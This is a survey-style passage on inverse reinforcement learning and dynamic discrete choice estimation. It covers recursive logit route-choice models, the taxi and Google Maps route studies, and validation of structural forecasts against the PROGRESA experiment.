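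The best run is the one whose estimate is closest to the true cost, which an analyst with real data cannot observe. More than 80% of runs ended with an error at least 50% above that of the best run for the same setup, both with the new estimators and with the standard likelihood methods. Oğuz and Bray therefore recommend at least 21 starting points, which is practical because their method is fast.

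Oğuz and Bray prove that the estimates are approximately normal, and that a second version with better weights is as precise as maximum likelihood. Both results treat the transition probabilities as known. Adusumilli and Eckardt point out that estimating them adds variance to the estimate of θ even when states are discrete, so standard errors that ignore this step are too small. The proof also requires different values of θ to imply different choices. Neural networks violate this, since swapping two hidden units changes θ but not the reward. The theory therefore covers an ordinary parametric cost function better than the networks for which the method was designed.

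Khwaja and Srivastava (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Computationally Efficient Conditional Choice Simulation Estimation*, speed up an older estimator that simulates future paths from estimated choice and transition probabilities. The older version updates only the value of the state and action where each path begins, does so only when the path ends, and ignores everything after that. With a discount factor of β = 0.95, cutting a path off after 20 periods omits 36% of the value of a constant reward. Their method updates every state and action that the path visits, and uses the current estimate of the next value in place of the missing future value.

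In the paper's simulations of machine replacement and food purchases, the method was up to three or four orders of magnitude more accurate than the older estimator, while using paths up to ten times shorter. With 5.77 million states, it was 6 to 14 times faster. Because it stores a separate value for each state and action, it avoids the approximation error that grows with 1/(1 − β), but it does not share information between similar states. The accuracy figures compare parameter estimates with their true values, so they do not show whether the standard errors are correct.

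Some economic models are easy to simulate but have likelihoods that are infeasible to compute. Tetsuya Kaji, Elena Manresa and Guillaume Pouliot (2023) estimate such models in *An Adversarial Approach to Structural Estimation*. As in AIRL, a classifier is trained to distinguish simulated observations from real ones, but here the economic model itself is the simulator, and the analyst chooses the parameters that make the two hardest to distinguish. With a sufficiently rich classifier and a correct model, the estimator is as precise as maximum likelihood. If the model is wrong, the estimator still converges at the usual 1/√n rate. Applying the method to saving by the elderly, they found that the wish to leave a bequest matters across the wealth distribution, not only for the rich.

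### How precise an estimate can be

Adusumilli and Eckardt's standard errors apply to a reward with a few parameters. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* covers the case where neither the reward nor the transitions have a parametric form. The analyst then estimates a single number that depends on them, such as the value of a given treatment policy or the agent's value after one option is banned.

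The central tool is the influence function, which gives the first-order effect of each observed sequence of choices on the estimate. The efficiency bound is the smallest possible variance of this effect, and no well-behaved estimator can have a smaller large-sample variance without further assumptions. The influence function has one part for errors in estimating log π, which replaces the unobserved reward, and another for errors in estimating the transitions. The transition part is the same as when rewards are observed, so formulas from that literature also apply here.

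The estimator computes the target from flexible estimates of π and the transitions, then corrects that estimate with the average estimated influence. It reaches the bound and gives valid confidence intervals if the flexible estimates converge fast enough. Adusumilli and Eckardt conjecture, but do not prove, that their corrected estimator also reaches the bound for θ.

The theory also requires every action to have a probability well above zero, which is restrictive in economic data. Errors in log π grow quickly for rare actions. With Rust's 60 replacements, the log of the overall replacement rate has a standard error of about 0.13, or roughly $100 at his estimates of σ. Estimates of the rate at particular mileages are less precise still.

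### When a transition model is worth having

Leaving out the transition model can make estimates less precise. Adusumilli and Eckardt find that Rust's method is more precise than TD estimation if the analyst knows the transition probabilities. If only their parametric form is known, estimating their parameters jointly with θ is also more precise than TD estimation. In practice, economists almost always estimate the transitions first and then treat them as given. This two-step approach is more precise than TD estimation when the transition model is simple, but less precise when it has many parameters. With continuous states and no parametric form for the transitions, the two-step estimator no longer converges at the 1/√n rate. Rust's bus data are close to the most favourable case for the two-step approach, because a bus's mileage rises by at most two intervals a month and the same few probabilities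 apply at every mileage.

A correct parametric form also helps the analyst predict beyond the data. Kang and colleagues suggest that, after a change in rewards such as a subsidy, the analyst can attach the new rewards to the old records and run a reinforcement learning algorithm on them, still without estimating p. This works as long as the old records cover the states and actions that the new behaviour leads to. If replacement engines become more expensive, managers will run buses to higher mileages, where Kang and colleagues had almost no records and GLADIUS's errors were largest.

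If the change affects the transitions, as better engine oil would, the analyst needs a model of them, because the old records show only how engines wore with the old oil. Adusumilli and Eckardt still see an advantage in estimating θ without a transition model and adding a flexible one afterwards for the prediction, because a mistake in that model then distorts the forecast but not the estimated rewards.

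## Drivers' routes: recursive logit and maximum-entropy path inference

Transport researchers and computer scientists have both fitted the logit model to GPS records of drivers, so route choice allows an unusually direct comparison between the two fields. A road network also suits the model. The state is the driver's position, and the actions are the road links that lead out of it. Each link leads to a known place, so the analyst can read the transitions off a map instead of estimating them.

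### Too many paths to list

The simplest approach is to treat each complete path as one option in McFadden's logit formula. But on a square grid, a driver going ten blocks east and ten blocks north has 184,756 shortest paths, and detours and loops make the number of possible paths infinite. The analyst also doesn't know which of these paths the driver considered. Transport researchers usually generate a short list of plausible paths for each trip. Zimmermann and Frejinger (2020), in *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior*, warn that this can bias estimates and make predictions inaccurate.

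For one origin and destination in a set of Shanghai taxi records, 59 trips followed 12 different paths. A model limited to the five shortest paths therefore gives zero probability to at least seven paths that drivers took. Rust added shocks to avoid this problem.

Mathematicians have also studied an inverse shortest path problem with no randomness. Zimmermann and Frejinger describe a 1992 method by Burton and Toint that looks for link costs that make every observed path a shortest one, while staying as close as possible to a prior estimate. The method suits seismic waves, which take the quickest path through the Earth's crust. Drivers are less consistent, and sometimes the only costs that make all their paths shortest are zero on every link.

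### Recursive logit

*A link based network route choice model with unrestricted choice set* (Fosgerau, Frejinger and Karlstrom, 2013) replaced the single choice among paths with a sequence of choices among links. At each junction s, the driver draws a Gumbel shock for every outgoing link and takes the link with the highest total of reward, shock and continuation value V. The destination d is an absorbing state, where the trip ends and V(d) = 0. There is no discounting, so a minute at the end of the trip counts as much as a minute at the start.

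Write r(s,s′) for the reward of the link from s to s′, which is usually negative because driving takes time. With σ = 1, the soft Bellman equation is

V(s) = log Σ_s′ exp( r(s,s′) + V(s′) )

Taking exponentials and writing z(s) for exp(V(s)) gives

z(s) = Σ_s′ exp(r(s,s′)) z(s′), with z(d) = 1

This is a system of linear equations, which standard software solves quickly even for thousands of links. It is linear only because there is no discounting and the outcome of choosing each link is deterministic. With a discount factor β, z(s′) would be raised to the power β.

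The probability of taking the link to s′ is exp(r(s,s′) + V(s′) − V(s)). Along a path ζ from the origin o to the destination, each V(s′) cancels the −V(s′) of the next link. What remains is

P(ζ) = exp( r(ζ) − V(o) )

where r(ζ) is the total reward of the path. Since the probabilities sum to 1, z(o) must equal the sum of exp(r(ζ)) over all paths. This makes z(o) the same quantity as Z(θ) in the path model that Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008, and the two models give every path the same probability. Fosgerau and colleagues describe their model as a static logit with infinitely many alternatives. Path entropy and causal entropy also lead to the same model here, because the road network adds no randomness of its own.

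The idea of summing over paths without listing them predates both groups' work. Zimmermann and Frejinger trace it to a 1971 model by Dial, which distributes traffic over a network when travel times are known.

### A network with three junctions

Suppose a driver can go from o to d directly, at a reward of −2, or through a junction m, at −1 for each of the two links. Another link leads from m back to o, also at −1. The equations are

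z(o) = e^{−2} + e^{−1} z(m)

z(m) = e^{−1} + e^{−1} z(o)

The solution is z(o) = 0.313 and z(m) = 0.483, so V(o) = −1.161 and V(m) = −0.728. At o, the driver takes the direct link with probability 0.135/0.313 = 0.432 and the link to m with probability 0.568. At m, the driver continues to d with probability 0.762 and returns to o with probability 0.238. The probability of a path is the product of its link probabilities.

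| Path | Total reward | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| o, d | −2 | 0.432 |
| o, m, d | −2 | 0.432 |
| o, m, o, d | −4 | 0.059 |
| o, m, o, m, d | −4 | 0.059 |
| All paths with two or more loops | −6 or less | 0.018 |

The two direct routes have equal rewards and equal probabilities, as the path model requires. Paths with loops have a total probability of 0.135, which is e^{−2}, the exponential of the reward for going round once. Few real drivers circle back this often, but the model allows it. The driver draws new shocks at each return to o, and only the negative rewards of the extra links discourage looping.

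### When loops make the values infinite

Without discounting, loops can also make the values infinite, as in the earlier example of an agent with two loops. The same happens in this network if the direct link costs 0.6, each short link costs only 0.3, and a second road from m back to o also costs 0.3. Each extra round multiplies the total weight of the paths by 2e^{−0.6}, or 1.10. The linear equations still have a solution, z(o) = −11.2, but it is meaningless because a negative number has no real logarithm.

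In general, if the destination is reachable from every junction, the values are finite when the largest eigenvalue of a matrix M is below 1. The entries of M are exp(r(s,s′)) for links between junctions other than the destination. The largest eigenvalue is 0.37 in the first network and 1.05 in the second. The condition fails when rewards are close to zero, because the entries of M are then close to 1.

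At the best-fitting weights the values are finite, because an infinite V(o) would give every observed trip a probability of zero. But an algorithm searching for those weights can reach others where the values are infinite. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, report failures to converge and large jumps in the loss when rewards came close to zero. (They write in the main text that the failure occurs when the eigenvalue drops below 1, apparently a slip, since rewards nearer zero raise it.) They proved that for a linear reward the weights that give finite values form a convex set, and they stayed inside it by carefully choosing starting values, step sizes and stopping rules.

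Another remedy changes the optimisation problem. Tran, Mai and Ha (2025), in *Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models*, treat the values as unknowns to be chosen along with the weights. They replace the soft Bellman equation with an inequality:

V(s) ≥ log Σ_s′ exp( r(s,s′) + V(s′) )

The log-likelihood of a trip is r(ζ) − V(o), so maximising it pushes V(o) down until the inequality becomes an equality at the states that affect V(o). Weights that make the values infinite cannot satisfy the inequality, so the algorithm can never choose them. The problem is convex, and standard conic optimisation software can solve it. In experiments on synthetic and real data, the method matched the accuracy of Rust's nested fixed point approach, avoided its numerical failures, and was often about ten times faster on moderate-sized problems. With a linear reward, the ordinary likelihood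 already has a single peak, so the main gain is stability, although Tran, Mai and Ha also present the guarantee of a global optimum as an advance.

Discounting also keeps the values finite, and Oyama and Hato introduced a discounted recursive logit in 2017. However, the discounted model no longer matches the path model. In the three-junction network with β = 0.9, the direct path has probability 0.405 and the path through m has 0.433, although their undiscounted rewards are equal. The total probability of paths with loops rises to 0.162 because the driver gives less weight to the cost of later links.

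Researchers often delete trips with loops from the data, but this does not remove loops from the model. In the three-junction network, suppose an analyst deletes all looping trips and estimates a common factor θ that multiplies every reward. The probability of each loop-free path is (1 − e^{−2θ})/2, which keeps rising with θ, so the best estimate is infinite. In a real network, drivers who choose slower routes keep the estimate finite, but deleting loops still biases it upwards. Ziebart and colleagues avoided much of the problem by restricting both the data and the model to a fixed class of reasonably good paths.

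### Roads that overlap

Recursive logit treats overlapping paths as separate options, just as plain logit treats the commuter's red and blue buses. Fosgerau and colleagues added a "link size" attribute that corrects the reward for overlap.

Mai, Fosgerau and Frejinger (2015), in *A nested recursive logit model for route choice analysis*, instead allowed each link its own shock scale σ_s:

V(s) = σ_s log Σ_s′ exp( [r(s,s′) + V(s′)] / σ_s )

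Suppose two of three equally good paths overlap. A scale of 1 at the first junction and 0.5 where the overlapping paths divide gives the three paths the same probabilities as the train and the two buses under nested logit with a dissimilarity of 0.5. With z(s) defined as exp(V(s)/σ_s), z(s′) enters the equation for z(s) raised to the power σ_s′/σ_s, so the equations are no longer linear and the analyst has to solve them by repeated approximation. On a real network, Mai and colleagues found that the nested model fitted significantly better than recursive logit and predicted held-out trips better.

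Fosgerau, Paulsen and Rasmussen drop the sequence of choices and model a traveller who spreads one unit of flow over the whole network. The traveller maximises the total reward of the flow minus a convex penalty, and the flow into each intermediate junction must equal the flow out. The penalty regularizes link flows rather than choice probabilities, and it makes substitution between routes depend on how much they overlap. Estimation needs only linear regression. According to the August 2026 review by Tran and colleagues, the drawback is that different combinations of paths can produce the same link flows, so the model may not determine the probability of any particular path.

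### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and Shanghai

Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. Their network had over 300,000 road segments and 900,000 transitions between them. They divided the records into about 13,000 trips and dropped roughly 30% as too short, too cyclic or too noisy. They trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the other 7,403. The reward had 22 features describing road types, speeds, turns and numbers of lanes.

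| Model | Average distance shared with the real route | Trips matching at least 90% of the distance | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | not defined |
| Margin-based IRL | 75.3% | 46.6% | not defined |
| Softmax of the ordinary Q, as in Bayesian IRL | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

The difference in log probability means that the maximum-entropy model made a typical route about 2.9 times as probable as the Bayesian IRL model did. It also matched the drivers' routes more closely, by a smaller but statistically significant margin. The learned weights can be interpreted in seconds. For example, each road segment adds a fixed 1.4 seconds, which penalises routes made of many short streets.

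In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) used the same drivers' records to predict the next turn and to infer a destination from a partly completed trip. Under the path model, once a driver has gone from o to s, the probability of each destination d is proportional to its prior probability times exp(V_d(s) − V_d(o)), where V_d is the value function for a trip to d. If two destinations have equal prior probabilities, and the drive so far has raised the value for one by 2 and lowered it for the other by 1, the first is now e³, or about 20, times as likely as the second.

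*A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (Zhao and Liang, 2022) compared both traditions on taxi records from part of Shanghai in April 2015. The network had 712 links. The study used 24,470 trips of at least 15 links, because on shorter trips about 80% of drivers took the shortest path and the models hardly differed. Its method adapts adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a classifier alongside a simulated learner, so that the reward can depend on the destination. The method predicted routes better than recursive logit and a standard path-based logit, even with 100 training trips and for destinations that did not appear in training.

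AIRL needed much more computation to reach this accuracy. With 10,000 training trips, it took about five hours to train and another hour to prepare the features, compared with four minutes for recursive logit. AIRL also used more information, including the shortest distance from each link to the destination and the number of turns on the way, while recursive logit used only the features of each link and turn. When Zhao and Liang removed the destination features from AIRL, the simulated driver often got stuck in a loop, and the edit distance (the share of a route that needs changing to match a real one) rose from 0.23 to 0.83.

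The destination features make the reward harder to interpret. Zhao and Liang found that the remaining distance mattered most, and concluded that drivers prefer shorter routes. But a bonus for getting closer to the destination is a form of potential shaping, which does not change choices when there is no discounting. This bonus may therefore include part of the value of the rest of the trip, which recursive logit represents separately in V.

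### Google Maps

Rawat and Rust describe the study by Barnes and colleagues as the largest published real-world application of IRL. Its road network has about 200 million states, and its training set contained 110 million trips, recorded over two weeks while people used the app's navigation mode.

Learning a reward is more practical than learning a policy for a service that answers requests for any origin and destination, because a table of policies needs separate entries for every destination, while the reward needs one number per link. Google can compute these numbers once, store them and use a fast search to find the route with the highest total reward, which is also the most likely route under the path model.

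To reduce the computation needed for training, Barnes and colleagues divided the world into regions with separate rewards, merged junctions that offer no real choice, and started the values from the best single path. In the three-junction network, this means starting V(o) at −2, much closer to the true −1.16 than the usual minus infinity. Their main change was a driver model in which drivers choose by the soft rule for the first H steps and then follow the single best path. With H = 1 this is the Bayesian IRL model, and with no limit on H it is maximum entropy. Any finite H avoids infinite values. H = 10 gave the best accuracy and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may consider all paths only up to some horizon.

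The table shows how often the predicted route exactly matched the driver's route in nine test cities, for different kinds of reward. The best hand-designed rule before this study, which adds penalties for things like U-turns to the travel time, matched 42.7% of trips.

| Reward | Parameters worldwide | Exact matches | Average negative log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in road features | 3,900 | 45.5% | 3.93 |
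| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% | 3.59 |
| One parameter per road link | 360 million | 49.3% | 26.75 |
| Neural network plus one parameter per link | 360 million | 50.3% | 2.88 |

The choice of reward mattered much more than the algorithm. With the most flexible reward, Bayesian IRL matched 49.9% of trips, maximum entropy 50.1% and the ten-step compromise 50.3%. With a linear reward, Bayesian IRL and maximum entropy differed by at most 0.03 percentage points. How the model divides probability among overlapping paths therefore seems to matter little when the aim is to pick a single route.

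The neural network alone would be the better choice for predicting how many people will take each route. The model with one parameter per link and no neural network picks the right route more often, but it gives far lower probabilities to the routes drivers actually took.

The final model, trained on worldwide data, raised exact matches for driving from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16%. For two-wheelers, the gain in the test cities was about 24%. These figures measure agreement with the routes users took, not whether the new routes were faster or more pleasant. The trips come from navigation mode, so many drivers were probably following a route the app had suggested, and the data partly reflect its earlier recommendations.

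The parameters for individual links can also compensate for mistakes in the data. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the model learned a large positive reward for the gated segment, which cancelled the mistaken private-road penalty. This improves the recommended routes, but an economist who read the reward as a preference would wrongly conclude that drivers value the segment itself.

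### Tolls and closures

Tests on taxi trips in Pittsburgh and Shanghai and on Google Maps all compared predictions with other trips on the same network. In their 2026 review, Tran and colleagues find little evidence on how well such models predict responses to actual interventions or transfer between networks. Zhao and Liang removed one link from the Shanghai network and predicted the new routes for a single origin and destination. They had no data from a real closure to compare with, so they could only judge that the result looked reasonable.

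Under recursive logit, closing a link leaves the odds between the remaining paths unchanged, so the predicted probabilities are the old ones scaled up to sum to 1. All rewards that explain the old choices therefore give the same prediction, as with the ban on replacing lightly worn engines. The assumption that drivers spread out in proportion to the old shares is doubtful, though. If a road closes on one of two overlapping routes, most of its drivers will probably switch to the other, as nested recursive logit predicts. A real closure would therefore be a good test between the two models.

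Predicting how drivers will respond to a toll requires more information. Neither Ziebart and colleagues' 22 features nor Zhao and Liang's features include a price, so the fitted rewards don't capture how drivers trade money against time. An analyst could take a value of time from another source. At $30 an hour, for example, a $3 toll is equivalent to six minutes of driving. But the prediction would then depend on that figure as much as on the fitted reward. Predicting the use of a new road is even harder, because the analyst has to build the road's reward entirely from its features, and a model with a separate parameter for each link has no estimate for the new one.

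Tolls and closures also change travel times on other roads, because drivers who avoid one road slow down traffic on others. A route choice model for one traveller takes travel times as given. To predict the full effect, planners compute the path probabilities, multiply them by the number of trips to get the flow on each link, update the travel times and repeat until the flows and times agree. An error in the estimated response to travel time affects every round, and matching individual trips on an unchanged network does not directly test the predicted traffic pattern.

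## Estimating parameters or producing good behaviour

A planner forecasting the effect of a toll and an engineer building a navigation app can fit the same model to the same trips and still disagree about how good it is. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, traces this kind of disagreement to the difference between an "inference culture", in which economists try to understand the world, and a "control culture", in which reinforcement learning researchers try to act in it. Economists mostly work on estimating rewards and transitions, and get the best policy as a by-product. Control engineers usually take rewards and transitions as given and compute a good policy. IRL researchers combine the two, estimating a reward mostly for the behaviour it produces.

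### What counts as a good estimate

Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has changed so little that past data cannot show what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated other taxes. The simulations showed that a lower tax on new cars, combined with a higher one on petrol, could make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. To reach such a conclusion, economists need interpretable parameters that describe how people weigh price against everything else. They also need standard errors, because a finance ministry will want to know how far off the figures might be.

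An engineer would ask how much reward a trained policy collects (its return) and how far this falls short of the expert's return (the imitation gap), and can measure both by running the policy. Rawat points out that reinforcement learning researchers usually own the simulator and can generate millions of trajectories, so they are short of computing time rather than data. Econometricians have a fixed record of what people did, and worry that a different model could have produced the same record.

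These habits affect the choice of reward function. Economists tend to use a few interpretable parameters, such as the cost of an engine, while the Google Maps reward has 360 million parameters. Rawat and Rust mention a compromise by Yuebing Liang and colleagues (2025), who trained a neural network with AIRL and then fitted an ordinary logit model to its choice probabilities. The logit coefficients are easy to interpret, but they describe the network, including its errors about people.

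Economists treat the discount factor β as a claim about how patient people are, while engineers can treat it as a training setting and change it if that improves the policy. In the engine example, an analyst who assumed β = 0 fitted the old choices perfectly but mispredicted the response to a price rise, an error that would not show up in any imitation score.

IRL researchers usually call the people they observe experts, which suggests that their behaviour is worth copying. Economists mostly study ordinary people, and their forecasts have to account for those people's mistakes and differences.

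### One paper, two scores

Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026), in the latest version of the paper that introduced GLADIUS, report both reward error on simulated buses and return on three standard control tasks, including landing a simulated spacecraft. In the control tasks, the experts are programs trained by reinforcement learning. Each method learns from one to 15 recorded episodes and then runs for 100 episodes.

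Both sets of tests compare GLADIUS with behavioural cloning and IQ-Learn. IQ-Learn, which Divyansh Garg and colleagues published in 2021, looks for Q values whose policy visits the same states and actions as the expert.

| Method | Reward error, 1,000 buses | Landing score, 1 demonstration | Landing score, 15 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLADIUS | 0.5% | 107% | 106% |
| IQ-Learn | 113% | 84% | 107% |
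| Behavioural cloning | 72% | 103% | 107% |

The landing score is the policy's return as a percentage of the expert's average, so a lucky or slightly better policy can score above 100%. With 15 demonstrations, the three methods perform almost the same. In another task, balancing a pole on a cart, all three scored 100% from a single demonstration.

The reward errors are very different. IQ-Learn's error was 114% with data from 50 buses and 119% with 5,000, so more data did not help. Guessing that every reward was zero would have given a smaller error, 100%. Kang and colleagues explain that IQ-Learn's Q values need not satisfy the Bellman equation, so subtracting the discounted future value from them does not leave the reward. Cloning has a simpler problem, since choices alone leave one number per state undetermined.

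The two scores come from different tasks, so the experiments do not show that IQ-Learn would imitate the bus manager well. In theory cloning would, because with enough data it recovers the manager's choice probabilities, whatever reward is inferred. The comparison also favours GLADIUS, which uses the known reward of an anchor action, information that cloning cannot use. Kang and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that cloning consistently beats GLADIUS at imitation. GLADIUS was ahead on the landing task with one and three demonstrations, and cloning was ahead every time only in the third task, swinging up a two-link arm.

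An agent can also perform a task well and still be a poor model of how people do it. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 study by Adrian Remonda and colleagues in which racing agents, trained on a reward for lap time, matched human speed but controlled the car quite differently.

### Forecasts checked against real changes

Economists seldom get to compare a forecast with the outcome of a real reform. In an early example, Robin Lumsdaine, James Stock and David Wise (1992) studied a firm whose pension plan encouraged workers to stay until 55 and leave before 65. In 1982 the firm offered a bonus to workers over 55 who retired. The researchers used only earlier data to forecast who would leave, and their dynamic model did better than a statistical model without preferences.

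The best-known test uses PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that pays poor families whose children attend school at least 85% of the time. The payments rise with the child's grade, and a family's total cash transfer averaged about a quarter of its income. To evaluate the programme, the government assigned 320 villages to receive it and 186 to serve as controls. In their 2003 working paper *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model of Child Schooling and Fertility* (published as an article in 2006), Todd and Wolpin estimated parents' preferences from families who had not received any subsidy, using data from the control villages and from the other villages before payments began.

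Nobody in these data had faced a different price of schooling, so Todd and Wolpin relied on children's wages. A child at school gives up a wage, so a subsidy and a lower wage both narrow the gap between what the family has when the child works and when the child studies. Wages vary with a village's distance from a city, and how families respond to them indicates how they would respond to a subsidy.

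In the model, couples decide each year whether to have another child and which children go to school, work or stay at home. It has three types of family, because a single set of preferences would have described almost no families. In the most common type, 85% of girls aged 12 to 15 attend school, compared with 37% in the next most common. The shocks are normal rather than Gumbel, so this tests forward-looking structural models in general rather than the logit rule.

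The table gives the subsidy's effect on attendance among children aged 12 to 15, in percentage points. The predictions differ because Todd and Wolpin made one for each of three unsubsidised groups. The measurements differ because each compares treated villages with control villages, with their own past attendance, or with both.

| Children | Predicted effect | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Girls | 6.4 to 10.1 | 7.9 to 11.5 |
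| Boys | 7.7 to 10.8 | 3.1 to 6.8 |
| Girls behind in school | 8.2 to 10.7 | 12.7 to 14.5 |
| Boys behind in school | 10.6 to 11.8 | 4.0 to 7.4 |

Todd and Wolpin write that the predictions track the experiment closely. That is fair for girls as a whole, but the predicted effect for boys is too large. The forecast of boys' attendance in the subsidised villages is much closer, at 77.1% against an actual 76.3%, but only because two errors nearly cancelled. The model overestimated the effect of the subsidy, and it predicted no change in the control villages, where boys' attendance rose from 68.8% to 72.5% without any subsidy.

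The benchmark is also noisy. The comparisons for boys use between 182 and 279 children per group, so if the samples are independent, the lowest estimate, 3.1 points, has a standard error of about six points. The experiment therefore cannot rule out the model's figure for boys, and it is a weaker check on the figure for girls than the close match suggests.

Unlike the experiment, the model can evaluate programmes that nobody tried. Todd and Wolpin calculated that the actual subsidy would raise girls' completed schooling by 0.54 years at a cost of about 26,000 pesos per family. Paying 43% more in grades 6 to 9 and nothing in earlier grades would raise it by 0.68 years for slightly less money. An unconditional 5,000 pesos a year would cost about nine times as much as the actual subsidy and add only 0.12 years. These figures assume that children's wages stay the same. If wages rose by 25% because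 fewer children worked, the gain from the actual subsidy would be only 85% as large for girls and 69% as large for boys.

Other researchers have questioned parts of this exercise. Orazio Attanasio, Costas Meghir and Ana Santiago let grant money affect schooling differently from money a child earns. Estimating this difference required data from subsidised families, so those families no longer provided a clean test of the model's predictions. *Minimizing Sensitivity to Model Misspecification* (2018) applies a simplified model, with one child and no fertility decision, to the same programme. It shows how a researcher can improve the forecast of a model that may be wrong without building a larger one.

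*Evaluating Conditional Cash Transfer Policies with Machine Learning Methods* (2018) is the most direct challenge to economists who defend structural models by their forecasts. It finds that machine-learning predictions for the same experiment had smaller average errors than the structural model's. It concludes that Lucas's warning about forecasting from past behaviour may not matter much for programmes like this one, although the structural model can be more sensible when data or explanatory variables are scarce. The result covers only one programme, and a smaller prediction error does not by itself establish which untried schedule would be best value.

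Assuming that people look ahead does seem to matter for longer-term forecasts. Todd and Wolpin recount that Michael Keane and Kenneth Wolpin (1997) estimated a model of careers on men aged 16 to 26 and forecast their occupations up to age 44. The model forecast white-collar work more accurately than a model without preferences did, but blue-collar work less accurately. A version in which men ignored the future gave forecasts that were not credible.

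IRL researchers run a different kind of test, in which they change the environment, train an agent on the inferred reward and measure how well it performs. Examples are the disabled ant trained with AIRL and the windy grids of Rolland and colleagues. In both cases, the researchers had built the environment and knew the true reward. They did not test whether the inferred reward would predict how the original expert would have adapted.

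Evidence from driving is more realistic but less direct. Rawat and Rust report that Yiren Lu and colleagues (2023) reduced safety failures by 38% when they added reinforcement learning to imitation. This is evidence against relying on imitation alone, but the study did not test an inferred reward. Rawat and Rust also cite Zhuang and colleagues (2024), whose inferred rewards guided vehicles in situations absent from the training data.

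### Whether the aims converge

The argument that the two goals converge is that both need an accurate reward if it will be used in a new environment. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car whose reward is estimated from city traffic. If the estimate confuses drivers' preferences with the way city traffic moves, the car may fail on country roads, for the same reason that an economist's forecast fails after a policy reform. Kang and colleagues likewise treat the precision of the estimated reward as the main measure of success in both fields.

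The engine example suggests that convergence is only partial. Suppose again that better oil stops a lightly worn engine from wearing. The economist wants to forecast how often the owner will now keep a heavily worn engine, and the correct answer is 0.382. The engineer wants a machine that manages the engine as cheaply as possible. Every approach in the table reproduces the owner's old choices exactly.

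| Approach | Machine's action when the engine is heavily worn | Machine's return from that state | Forecast of the owner keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | Replace | −2 | 0.382 |
| log π as the reward | Replace | −2 | 0.591 |
| Rewards in each state sum to 0 | Replace | −2 | 0.526 |
| Keeping anchored at 0 | Keep forever | −10 | 0.693 |
| Copying the old choices | Replace 41% of the time | −6.2 | 0.591 |

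Two of the wrong rewards produce the best policy but a bad forecast, because the best policy depends only on which action is better, while the forecast also depends on how much better it is. Even log π works as a reward for the engineer. If the advantage of replacing had been smaller, the wrong rewards might have led to the wrong action too.

If a reward forecasts the owner's choices exactly in the new environment, it can differ from the true reward only by potential shaping under the new transitions, so it also gives the machine the best policy. An economist's reward will therefore also work for the engineer if the noise model is right, but the reverse may not hold.

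*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* shows that log π already ranks policies correctly in the environment where the data came from, so engineers who stay there need even less. They can also ignore the scale of the reward, which an economist needs to express a loss in money. Engineers can test a policy in a simulator and retrain it if it fails, which a government cannot do with a tax reform.

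For transport, Tran and colleagues propose choosing what to learn according to the question. A policy can be enough for prediction, but interpreting behaviour requires identified preferences or a reward shown to be stable across settings. Forecasting congestion also requires a model of how travellers affect one another. They accept held-out trips as evidence of predictive performance on the same network. To judge whether a method has recovered preferences, they ask for real interventions or data whose true parameters are known.
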